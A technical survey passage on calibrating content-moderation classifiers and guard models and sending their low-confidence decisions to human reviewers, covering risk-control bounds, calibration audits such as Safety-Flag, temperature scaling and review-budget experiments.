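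Simulations like these show how the density of scores and the review budget interact. They can't show whether a real classifier's errors lie near its threshold, because they assume perfect calibration, with each item's score setting the probability that it is harmful. They also assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

Muric and Minton also applied the method to a real system that matches database records, and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs sent to review. They had no true labels for these pairs and assumed that the scores were calibrated, so the estimate has the same limits as the simulations. If 2% of the pairs scored at 0.01 were matches, the estimate would include only half of the missed matches among them.

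### Certifying an error rate from labeled examples

An operator with labeled examples can measure errors instead of assuming them. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, *selection with guaranteed risk*, takes a trained classifier, a confidence function, m labeled examples, a target error rate r\* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. It then searches for a confidence threshold:

1. Sort the examples by confidence.
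2. Take the confidence of the middle example in the current search range as a trial threshold.
3. Count the n examples at or above the trial threshold and the k errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate of such items.
5. If b is below r\*, try a lower threshold, which automates more items. Otherwise, try a higher one.
6. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

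If confidence is distance from the decision threshold, the result is the half-width of a symmetric band. The bound in step 4 is the solution b of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n items if the true error rate is b. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the algorithm to identifying molecules, calls this the Clopper–Pearson bound. The search divides δ by the number of rounds because each threshold it tries is another chance for a lucky sample to mislead us.

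With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, the search takes 13 rounds. Even if the classifier makes no errors on the automated examples, certifying an error rate of 1% requires 943 of them, and certifying 0.1% requires about 9,500.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two other ways to allow for the search over thresholds. One fixes a grid of thresholds in advance and divides δ by the size of the grid. The other chooses the threshold on one set of examples and certifies it on a separate set, which leaves δ undivided. With δ = 0.05 and no observed errors, certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 automated examples for a single threshold and 757 for a grid of 100, though the single threshold also needs the examples used to choose it. A wide band leaves fewer items automated, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out that error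 estimates become unstable when few remain. By its formula, an estimate from 100 items has a probability of up to 27% of being off by more than ten percentage points.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on image classifiers with δ = 0.001, and in every reported run the error rate on held-out images stayed below the target. But the published bounds look tighter than the formula allows. At the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the classifier made about 31 errors on the 3,911 accepted images in the calibration half. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts, but the published bound is 0.99%. A sample of that size seems too small to guarantee 1% with 99.9% confidence.

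The share of items left automated depended heavily on the task. A 2% target left 85% of CIFAR-10 images automated, but only 21% of those in CIFAR-100, where the classifier was much less accurate.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a simpler rule for losses that can only fall as a system becomes more cautious. For a loss of 0 or 1 per item, the rule picks the least cautious setting at which

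(number of errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labeled examples and α is the target. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next item is an error.

The rule suits the lower edge of the forum's band if an error is a harmful post that the system allows without review, because lowering the edge never adds errors. With 999 posts drawn at random from the forum's traffic and a target of 1%, the rule gives the highest edge that lets through at most nine harmful posts. The forum could also apply the rule to harmful posts alone, to bound the share of them that it misses. With 999 harmful posts and a target of 5%, it could let through at most 49.

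Widening the band can raise or lower the error rate among automated items, because it changes both the number of errors and the number of items. If 1,000 automated items contain 20 errors, the rate is 2.0%. If a wider band removes 100 of those items but only one error, the rate rises to 2.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their guarantee can fail by any amount for losses that rise and fall in this way.

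*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extended the guarantee with a correction that depends on how far the threshold moves when one labeled example is left out. If errors become steadily rarer as confidence rises, the threshold hardly moves and the correction is small. On ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 labeled examples and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was 0.006. Accuracy on the automated images was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling the labeled data and left for future work a proof that this estimate is reliable.

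Conformal risk control also gives a weaker guarantee than Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm. Their algorithm limits the chance that the threshold an operator deploys has an error rate above the target, whereas the conformal guarantee holds only on average over all the labeled samples the operator might have drawn. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels missed in medical images, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded 10%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two kinds of guarantee. Its method uses one dataset to certify a design with high probability, and abstains on every item if it can't, but the certified error rate is still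 an average over a second labeled sample.

### Adaptive confidence gates

These methods set the band once and don't change the classifier's scores. *CAREFUL JUDGE* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead presents CARE, a system that learns from human labels as they arrive and sets a separate confidence threshold for each item. CARE corrects the classifier's score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns where past predictions differed from human labels and makes similar corrections for similar inputs. Confidence is then the class probability of the corrected score, which still measures distance from 0.5.

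To set the threshold, CARE keeps several copies of the corrected model, each trained without some of the labels, and tests each copy on an example it was not trained on. A correct answer scores zero, and a wrong answer scores the copy's confidence, so confident mistakes score highest. For a new item x, the threshold is:

λ(x) = the (1 − ε/2)/W quantile of the scores + γ(x)

Here ε is the tolerated error rate and W is the share of the total weight held by copies that agree with the main model's decision. The quantile uses only those copies. The weights correct for reviewers seeing a selected set of items. The last term, γ(x), is the largest amount by which the main model is more confident than an agreeing copy. CARE escalates an item if its confidence is at or below λ(x), or if a separate rule picks it because its label would be useful for learning. When W is below 1 − ε/2, the threshold λ(x)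 is infinite. At a tolerance of 5%, CARE therefore escalates any item on which copies with more than 2.5% of the weight disagree with the main model.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the final decision on an item is wrong with probability at most ε at any point in the process. This bound applies to all items together, and every reviewed item counts as correct, so the error rate among automated items can be higher than ε. In a test on driving scenarios with a 5% tolerance, CARE escalated 26.6% of items, and 4.36% of all final decisions were wrong. All of those errors were among the 73.4% of items that CARE decided alone, so its error rate on them was 5.9%.

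The test closest to content moderation used HateBench, a set of texts written by language models and labeled by people as hateful or not. The initial confidence signal was how far each detector's score was from 0.5. The table shows the results for Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, at a 5% tolerance. The share sent to review includes the texts labeled to set up each method.

| Method | Sent to review | Errors among all items | Errors among automated items |
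|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold on the original confidence | 54.0% | 4.01% | 8.7% |
| CARE without continued learning | 28.3% | 3.75% | 5.2% |
| Full CARE | 21.5% | 3.71% | 4.7% |

About four fifths of the reduction in reviews came from correcting the scores once, before any continued learning. The correction used the text itself as well as the detector's scores, so the experiment is better evidence for improving a score than for relying on its original distance from the threshold.

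Across eight detectors, CARE sent between 15.6% and 30.2% of items to review. Its average error rate ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, so it exceeded the 5% tolerance for at least one detector. The proof does not strictly apply to these runs because the experiments approximated some calculations and merged the two escalation rules. The experiments also used benchmark labels in place of human reviewers, so the results do not account for reviewer mistakes.

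### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees require labeled examples that resemble future traffic. The labels from a review team's ordinary work don't meet this requirement because they come almost entirely from inside the band. To learn about confident errors, an operator must also label a random sample of the automated items. Even a good sample goes out of date as traffic changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that an operator can reweight the examples if they know how much more or less common each type of input has become. Otherwise, the bound loosens as the new traffic moves away from the old. People who rewrite harmful posts until they pass the filter change the traffic in ways that are hard to predict. Malware researchers, who face similar opponents, have used conformal methods to detect such changes.

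The guarantees also apply only to the average error rate. If 1% of posts are harmful, a forum that allows every post without review has a 1% error rate, so it meets a 1% target while missing every harmful post. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of misses and false alarms to future work. Conformal risk control can bound each type of error separately, as in the example with 999 harmful posts.

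Averages can hide differences between groups of users in the same way. Suppose 90% of a forum's automated posts are in English and the rest are in other languages, with error rates of 1% and 11% respectively. The overall error rate is 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed how to meet several targets at once by using the most cautious setting that any target requires. However, a target for each language needs labeled examples in that language.

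A poor confidence score can satisfy any of these bounds only by escalating most items. In the driving test, a quick simulation predicted whether a more detailed one would show a near-collision. For 960 of the 2,000 test scenarios, the quick simulation found no collision course, which put its probability of safety at the maximum of 0.999999. It was wrong in 6% to 7% of these cases. These confident errors made up about 3% of all scenarios, and no band could separate them from the correct decisions that had the same score. At a 1% tolerance, the method that calibrated the original confidence escalated every scenario. At 5% it escalated about half, and the error rate still exceeded the target in the two groups of scenarios where the quick simulation had found no collision course.

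## Benchmark audits of calibration and error ranking

Two audits bear most directly on how well calibrated real moderation models are and how well their scores rank errors. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models in 2024, and Hu tested ten moderators in 2026. Both also tried to repair the scores with methods that are older than guard models.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the 1990s, outputs a score f that is not a probability. Platt (1999) trained an SVM as usual and then fitted a sigmoid to its outputs:

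P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(A·f + B))

A sets how steeply the probability rises with f, and B sets where it crosses 0.5. Both are fitted on labeled examples by minimising the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the true label). Platt also softened the labels. With N₊ harmful examples, the target for each is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) instead of 1, so with 98 harmful examples, each target is 0.99. This stops a small sample from pushing the fit towards certainty. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, showed that Platt's published fitting procedure might not converge, and gave a more stable one.

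Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that minimises squared error. Because it doesn't assume a sigmoid, it can correct more kinds of distortion, but it gives every score on the same step the same probability, so some items with different original scores become tied.

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that by 2017 this was no longer true of the larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Their explanation was that once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the log loss.

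Their preferred repair, temperature scaling, divides the logit z by one positive number T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Fitting the temperature by log loss on held-out examples cut the large network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, while isotonic regression reached 4.99%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that with two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the intercept fixed at zero. It therefore can't move a score across 0.5.

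In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) traced temperature scaling back to a 1958 calibration test by David Cox. They proved that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted label. They also described a failure case in which the classifier makes no errors on the examples used for fitting, so the best temperature is zero and every score is pushed to 0 or 1. For example, fitting the temperature on 100 easy examples that a guard model classifies correctly would make the model more confident. Requiring the temperature to be at least 1 prevents this.

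### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues posted the first broad audit of guard models in October 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The audit covered nine guards and twelve benchmarks. All nine guards could label responses, and six could also label prompts. One benchmark consisted of jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training.

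Among the guards, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on ordinary prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. A guard's calibration could vary widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The benchmarks differ a lot in composition, which probably explains some of this variation. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, while 87% of those in the ToxicChat test set are safe.

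Liu and colleagues concluded that guard models tend to be overconfident. On the test prompts of WildGuardMix, a benchmark from WildGuard's developers, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The Llama Guard models mostly erred by allowing harmful prompts. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe ones. If its misses were as confident as its other predictions, many scored near zero, so escalating only prompts with scores around 0.5 would not catch them.

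A high ECE can also come from underconfidence. Llama Guard missed 13.0% of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests but had an ECE of 32.6%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. At least 19.6 percentage points must therefore come from groups of decisions that were right more often than their confidence implied.

On the audit's jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues took as a reason to doubt its reliability. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of decisions were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If both figures describe the same decisions, at least 21 points of the ECE therefore come from underconfidence. In an escalation system, underconfidence mostly causes unnecessary reviews. The result doesn't rule out confident errors on new attacks,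 since the ECE combines overconfidence and underconfidence.

Calibration also varied with the language model that wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala. These subsets had only 33 to 69 responses each, spread over up to 15 bins. ECE estimates from small samples tend to be too high, so some of the variation is probably noise.

A response guard's distance from the decision threshold can depend heavily on the prompt, even when the response is harmless. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which any guard should classify as safe. Llama Guard 3 gave this blank response an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones.

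### What the repairs achieved

Temperature scaling needs labeled examples, and an operator facing a new kind of traffic may have none. Contextual calibration avoids the need for labels. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, such as a space, and records its risk score p₀. Dividing each class probability by its value for the empty input, then rescaling so that the two add up to 1, gives

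p′ = (p / p₀) / (p / p₀ + (1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

Contextual calibration subtracts the empty input's logit from the logit of every score, so it changes only the intercept, unlike temperature scaling, which changes only the slope. Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a risk score of 0.245, so any prompt that originally scored above 0.245 scores above 0.5 after contextual calibration. This can change the guard's decisions, which temperature scaling can't do.

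The table gives the average ECE, in percent, before and after each repair. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes safe ones worded like harmful ones, and applied that temperature to every benchmark.

| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
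| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
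| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for five of six guards, but by at most three points, and on responses it made seven of nine guards worse. It can fail, as it did with WildGuard, which gave a blank prompt a risk score of 0.005. The calibration therefore multiplied the estimated odds of harm for every prompt by about 199, raising a score of 0.02 to 0.80. This cut the ECE from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, where 69% of prompts are safe.

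The researchers also tried batch calibration, which estimates the guard's bias from its average prediction on a batch of unlabeled items. It raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards. If a batch contains only harmful prompts, the average prediction should be high, but the method treats it as bias and corrects it.

Temperature scaling was more dependable. It lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of nine guards, but the gains were small, partly because the temperature came from a different benchmark, XSTest. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix, Llama Guard's ECE on that benchmark's test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature. They also searched only for temperatures up to 5, which may have limited some of the gains.

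All of these methods left the scores on jailbreak prompts badly calibrated. The average ECE across the six guards on these prompts was 50.8% originally, 49.1% after temperature scaling and 43.9% after contextual calibration.

Developers of newer guards report better calibration, though on benchmarks they chose. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its guard, the lowest of those it compared. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard trained to output only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. Training can also improve the calibration of older guards. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models for semantic robustness cut their ECE on one benchmark by 35% to 40%.

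### Safety-Flag

To compare guards and general-purpose language models on the same data, Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven benchmarks for Safety-Flag, about 1,400 in total, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. The items cover harmful requests and responses, safe prompts that look dangerous, immoral actions, jailbreaks, offensive dialogue and implicit hate speech. Hu converted each item's original label to "flag" or "do not flag". Two language models relabeled 150 of the items, and their labels mostly matched the converted ones, though less often on items from the Aegis benchmark.

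Six general-purpose models answered a two-option question about each item and stated a confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also computed a confidence from the probabilities of the two option tokens. The table uses the computed confidence. The primary ranking excludes Qwen2.5-32B because it ran with mixed numerical precision.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
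|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 5.9 | 0.038 |

The fitted temperatures are all well above 1, so all six models were overconfident. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.62 at Llama's temperature of 9.0 and 0.85 at OLMo's 2.7. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE far more than it did in the guard audit. Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the two halves had the same mix of content. An operator can expect a similar improvement only with labeled examples that resemble the traffic.

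Hu also calculated the ECE separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama it was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. About 85% of Llama's decisions on benign items were wrong, so an ECE that large means its average confidence on them was close to 0.9. Most of its false alarms must therefore have been far from the threshold. OLMo had the opposite pattern, with 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. These figures show which class the errors are in, but they are not a clean test of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a large ECE within one class. For example, if 80% of items scored 0.8 are harmful and the classifier flags them all, its accuracy is 100% on the harmful items and 0% on the benign ones, while its confidence is 0.8 on both.

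The comparison covers four guards on six of the benchmarks, excluding the one about immoral actions. The last column gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better.

| System | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
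| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |

The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model. WildGuard and Aegis had trained on data overlapping two of the benchmarks, but where there was no documented overlap, the guards' average ECE was only 0.13. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. An item outside a guard's policy can get a very low risk score however harmful it is.

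The results also depended on which letter was attached to which answer. When Hu swapped the letters for each of four general-purpose models on three benchmarks, the model switched between mostly flagging too much and mostly flagging too little in four of the twelve cases. On the immoral actions, OLMo missed 80% of harmful items with one lettering and 2% with the other. An operator who edits the prompt therefore has to refit the temperature and set the band again.

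### Good calibration with poor error ranking

OLMo had the lowest ECE in the primary ranking, so a buyer who looked only at calibration would choose it. The next table covers the case where a reviewer checks the less confident half of each model's decisions. The last column, calculated from Hu's error rates, is the share of all errors that the reviewer would see. A random half would contain 50% of the errors on average.

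| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, more confident half | Errors in the reviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.084 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.084 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.120 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.247 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.332 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.044 | 84% |

Review halves Gemma's error rate but leaves OLMo wrong on about a quarter of the items it decides without review. The 95% intervals for the two models' ECEs overlap slightly, while those for AURC are far apart, so OLMo's poor ranking is better established than its good calibration. Few teams can review half of their traffic. Reviewing a fifth of decisions finds from 25% of errors for Llama to 57% for Qwen2.5-32B.

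Hu measured the benefit of review by how much it lowered the error rate compared with random selection, and concluded that the benefit depends more on error ranking than on accuracy. But the measure also depends on accuracy. Llama had the second-largest reduction, 0.132, mainly because it made so many errors. Its AURC was the worst, and the less confident half of its predictions contained only 64% of its errors.

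Temperature scaling can't improve any of these ranking results, because it keeps the decisions in the same order when the threshold is 0.5. Better calibration can also come with worse ranking. For all six models, the stated confidence had a lower ECE than the token probabilities but a worse AURC. OLMo's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.040, against 0.127 for its token probabilities, but its AURC was 0.305 against 0.246. The stated confidence uses a ten-step scale, which leaves many ties and may partly explain its worse ranking.

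A formula from weather forecasting separates the two properties. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Murphy's decomposition, which *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) applies to language models, splits it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the observed frequency varies between groups with different stated probabilities, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall observed frequency.

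Suppose two confidence signals are computed for the same 1,000 decisions, of which 700 are right. The first gives every decision a confidence of 0.70. Its reliability and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second gives half of the decisions 0.70 and the other half 0.90, but the accuracies of these halves are 0.60 and 0.80. Its reliability and resolution are both 0.01, so its Brier score is also 0.21. The second signal has the worse ECE, 0.10 compared with 0, but only it helps to choose which decisions to review, because its less confident half contains 200 of the 300 errors.

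Good results on the confident items can also hide a poor signal. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that deferred any item below a confidence threshold. A version trained without a calibration objective had a high F1 on the items it decided, but only because it deferred most of the test set. Accuracy on the decided items is therefore meaningful only alongside coverage, the share of all items the guard decided.

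Distance from the threshold is of little use for ranking errors when nearly all of a guard's scores are 0 or 1. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a guard that reasoned before giving its verdict had 99.8% of its scores at these two values. When allowed to flag only 1% of benign items, it kept about a tenth of its recall. Temperature scaling cannot rank these scores because it leaves ties in place. A separate model that predicts whether the guard is right could provide a ranking, and *CorrectGuard* (2026) found that such models ranked errors well for both weak and strong guards.

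### Temperature scaling with another threshold

Temperature scaling preserves the order of distances from 0.5 because it is symmetric about 0.5. It maps 0.5 to itself and moves 0.2 and 0.8 towards the middle by the same amount. It is not symmetric about any other threshold between 0 and 1.

At a temperature of 2, the forum's operators would have to move the threshold from 0.20 to 0.333 to keep the same decisions.

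| | Original score | Distance from 0.20 | Scaled score | Distance from 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Post B | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.449 | 0.116 |

Post A was nearer to the threshold before scaling, but post B is nearer afterwards. Scaling would therefore reorder a queue sorted by distance, even though it adds no information about either post. Distances on the logit scale keep their order because scaling divides them all by the same number.

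However, the forum has a good reason to keep its threshold at 0.20. It chose that value by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms, and the value is correct for calibrated probabilities. If the threshold stays at 0.20 after scaling, the post that originally scored 0.18 scores 0.32, and the system blocks it. Hu's finding that temperature scaling leaves every decision unchanged applies to a threshold of 0.5. Calibration is meant to change some decisions when the threshold is based on the harm of each error.

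### Balanced benchmarks and rare harm

Half of the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, which makes it easy to compare false alarms with misses. Most real traffic contains much less harm, so a score calibrated on balanced data will be too high there.

Suppose that half of the items scored 0.5 in a balanced benchmark are harmful. A harmful item is then exactly as likely as a benign one to get that score, so the score is no evidence either way. If 1% of live traffic is harmful, an item with that score has about a 1% chance of being harmful. For other scores, the calculation works with odds, p / (1 − p):

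odds in traffic = odds on the benchmark × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.50 / 0.50)

The last part equals 1/99, so the odds fall by a factor of 99.

| Calibrated score on balanced data | Probability of harm when 1% of traffic is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 |
| 0.999 | 0.910 |

An escalation band from 0.40 to 0.60 on the benchmark's scale would send reviewers items with a 0.7% to 1.5% chance of being harmful. The forum's threshold of 0.20 corresponds to a benchmark score of 0.961, and its cost-based band from 0.05 to 0.80 corresponds to scores from 0.839 to 0.997. Someone measuring confidence as distance from 0.5 would therefore see all the posts worth reviewing as confident detections.

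This calculation assumes that harmful items have the same distribution of scores in traffic as in the benchmark, and that benign items do too. The assumption is doubtful for Safety-Flag because some of its benign items come from XSTest, whose developers wrote them to look dangerous. Ordinary benign posts probably score near 0.5 less often. If so, a score of 0.5 would be stronger evidence of harm, and the true figure would be above 1%.

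The share of flagged items that are harmful also depends on prevalence. At the error rates in Hu's comparison, 93% of the items that Llama Guard 3 flags in a balanced set are harmful. If 1% of the traffic were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only 12% of flagged items would be harmful.

Hu compared models by average error cost, accounting for prevalence, and found that OLMo had the lowest average cost when at most 5% of content is harmful. The comparison used each model's default threshold of 0.5. When 1% of content is harmful and both types of error are equally costly, OLMo's average cost is about 0.10 per item, compared with 0.01 for allowing everything. Raising the threshold would reduce the average cost more than choosing a different model at 0.5.

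A change in prevalence shifts every logit by the same amount, here −4.6. Temperature scaling can't correct for this because it has no intercept, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Contextual calibration shifts the logits, but by an amount that depends on the guard's output for a blank input, which is unrelated to prevalence. Platt scaling can correct both the slope and the intercept if the operator fits it to a random sample of live traffic. At 1% prevalence, a sample of 10,000 labeled items would contain only about 100 harmful ones.

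## Experiments on sending low-confidence items to human reviewers

Hu's figures for Safety-Flag show how many of a model's errors would reach a reviewer. The benefit of review also depends on how many items the team can read and how often its members decide difficult items correctly. Most experiments use the benchmark's own label as the reviewer's decision, which assumes that reviewers are always right.

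### Toxicity review with a fixed budget

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran an early study of this kind at Google, in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained BERT, a small language model, to score the toxicity of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.6% of which were toxic. They tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites, where 2.5% were toxic. A simulated moderator could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

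The researchers compared two ways of filling that budget. An uncertainty queue ranked comments by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of toxicity. This is equivalent to ranking them by how close p is to 0.5. A toxicity queue took the comments with the highest p, which is common practice. The study therefore compares distance from 0.5 with reviewing the highest-scoring comments first, but it does not test a band around any other threshold.

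To measure the combined system, Kivlichan and colleagues defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. With a perfect reviewer,

combined accuracy = classifier accuracy + budget × review efficiency

The plain BERT classifier labeled 92.3% of the Wikipedia test comments correctly. With a 5% budget and an efficiency of 0.40, for example, the combined accuracy would be 94.3%. The paper also reports a combined AUROC, which includes the reviewer's corrections. AUROC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one.

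The uncertainty queue consistently gave the higher combined AUROC, by about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, switching queues helped more than any change to the classifier. The gap in review efficiency reached more than 30 percentage points, partly because the toxicity queue is a poor way to find errors when reviewers can check only a few comments. It starts with comments scored close to 1, nearly all of which are toxic, so reviewers mostly confirm the classifier's decisions. A platform may still need that queue if its rules require a moderator to approve every removal, and the researchers suggested mixing the two queues in such cases.

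The toxicity queue gave the higher combined accuracy at budgets above about 10% on the Wikipedia comments and about 5% on the news comments. This is one-sided escalation, and it works here because most of the classifier's errors were false alarms. A long enough toxicity queue includes every flagged comment, so reviewers can correct those errors. If all the errors on the Wikipedia comments had been false alarms, the classifier would have flagged about 17% of the comments, and a 20% budget would cover all of the flagged ones.

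Four of the five versions of the classifier used more elaborate ways to estimate uncertainty, such as averaging ten separately trained networks, but these added little to what a single network's distance from 0.5 already showed about its errors. On the Wikipedia comments, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct decision 92.3% of the time in the plain network, compared with 92.8% in the best of the others trained in the same way.

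Kivlichan and colleagues also tried a training loss that gives less weight to easy comments. On the news comments, it raised the plain network's expected calibration error from 0.013 to 0.197, but the network's error ranking hardly changed, and the combined AUROC improved. Accuracy is a weaker guide than AUROC on these comments because allowing every comment would have been right 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the plain network.

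Later studies replaced the fixed formula p(1 − p) with signals learned from past errors and assigned a cost to each review. Most still assumed that the human reviewer is always correct.

### Predicting whether the language model is right

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision is right. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a content moderation company, and four of those seven had previously built one of the paper's two datasets.

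The language model answers each question with a single digit that stands for yes, no, inconclusive evidence or inconclusive definition (the policy doesn't settle the case). The probabilities of the digits provide three signals: the largest probability, the margin between the top two, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. If "yes" has a probability of 0.70, "no" 0.20 and "inconclusive evidence" 0.10, the largest probability is 0.70, the margin is 0.50 and the entropy is 1.16 bits. When only two answers have any real probability, all three signals depend on the same number and rank items identically, which probably explains why they performed almost equally well in these experiments.

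The second model also receives the confidence that the language model states, from 0 to 100, and a flag for each of the two inconclusive answers. It combines the signals by ridge regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of signals for item i, and zᵢ is 1 if the language model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the fit stable when signals overlap as much as these do. The researchers calibrated the result and escalated any item where the language model's estimated chance of being right fell below a cut-off.

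The experiments used nine language models and two datasets. One dataset contains 1,680 English texts that OpenAI labeled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other contains 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labeled for violence, drugs and children's content. The table compares how well the best single signal and the combined model found errors, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

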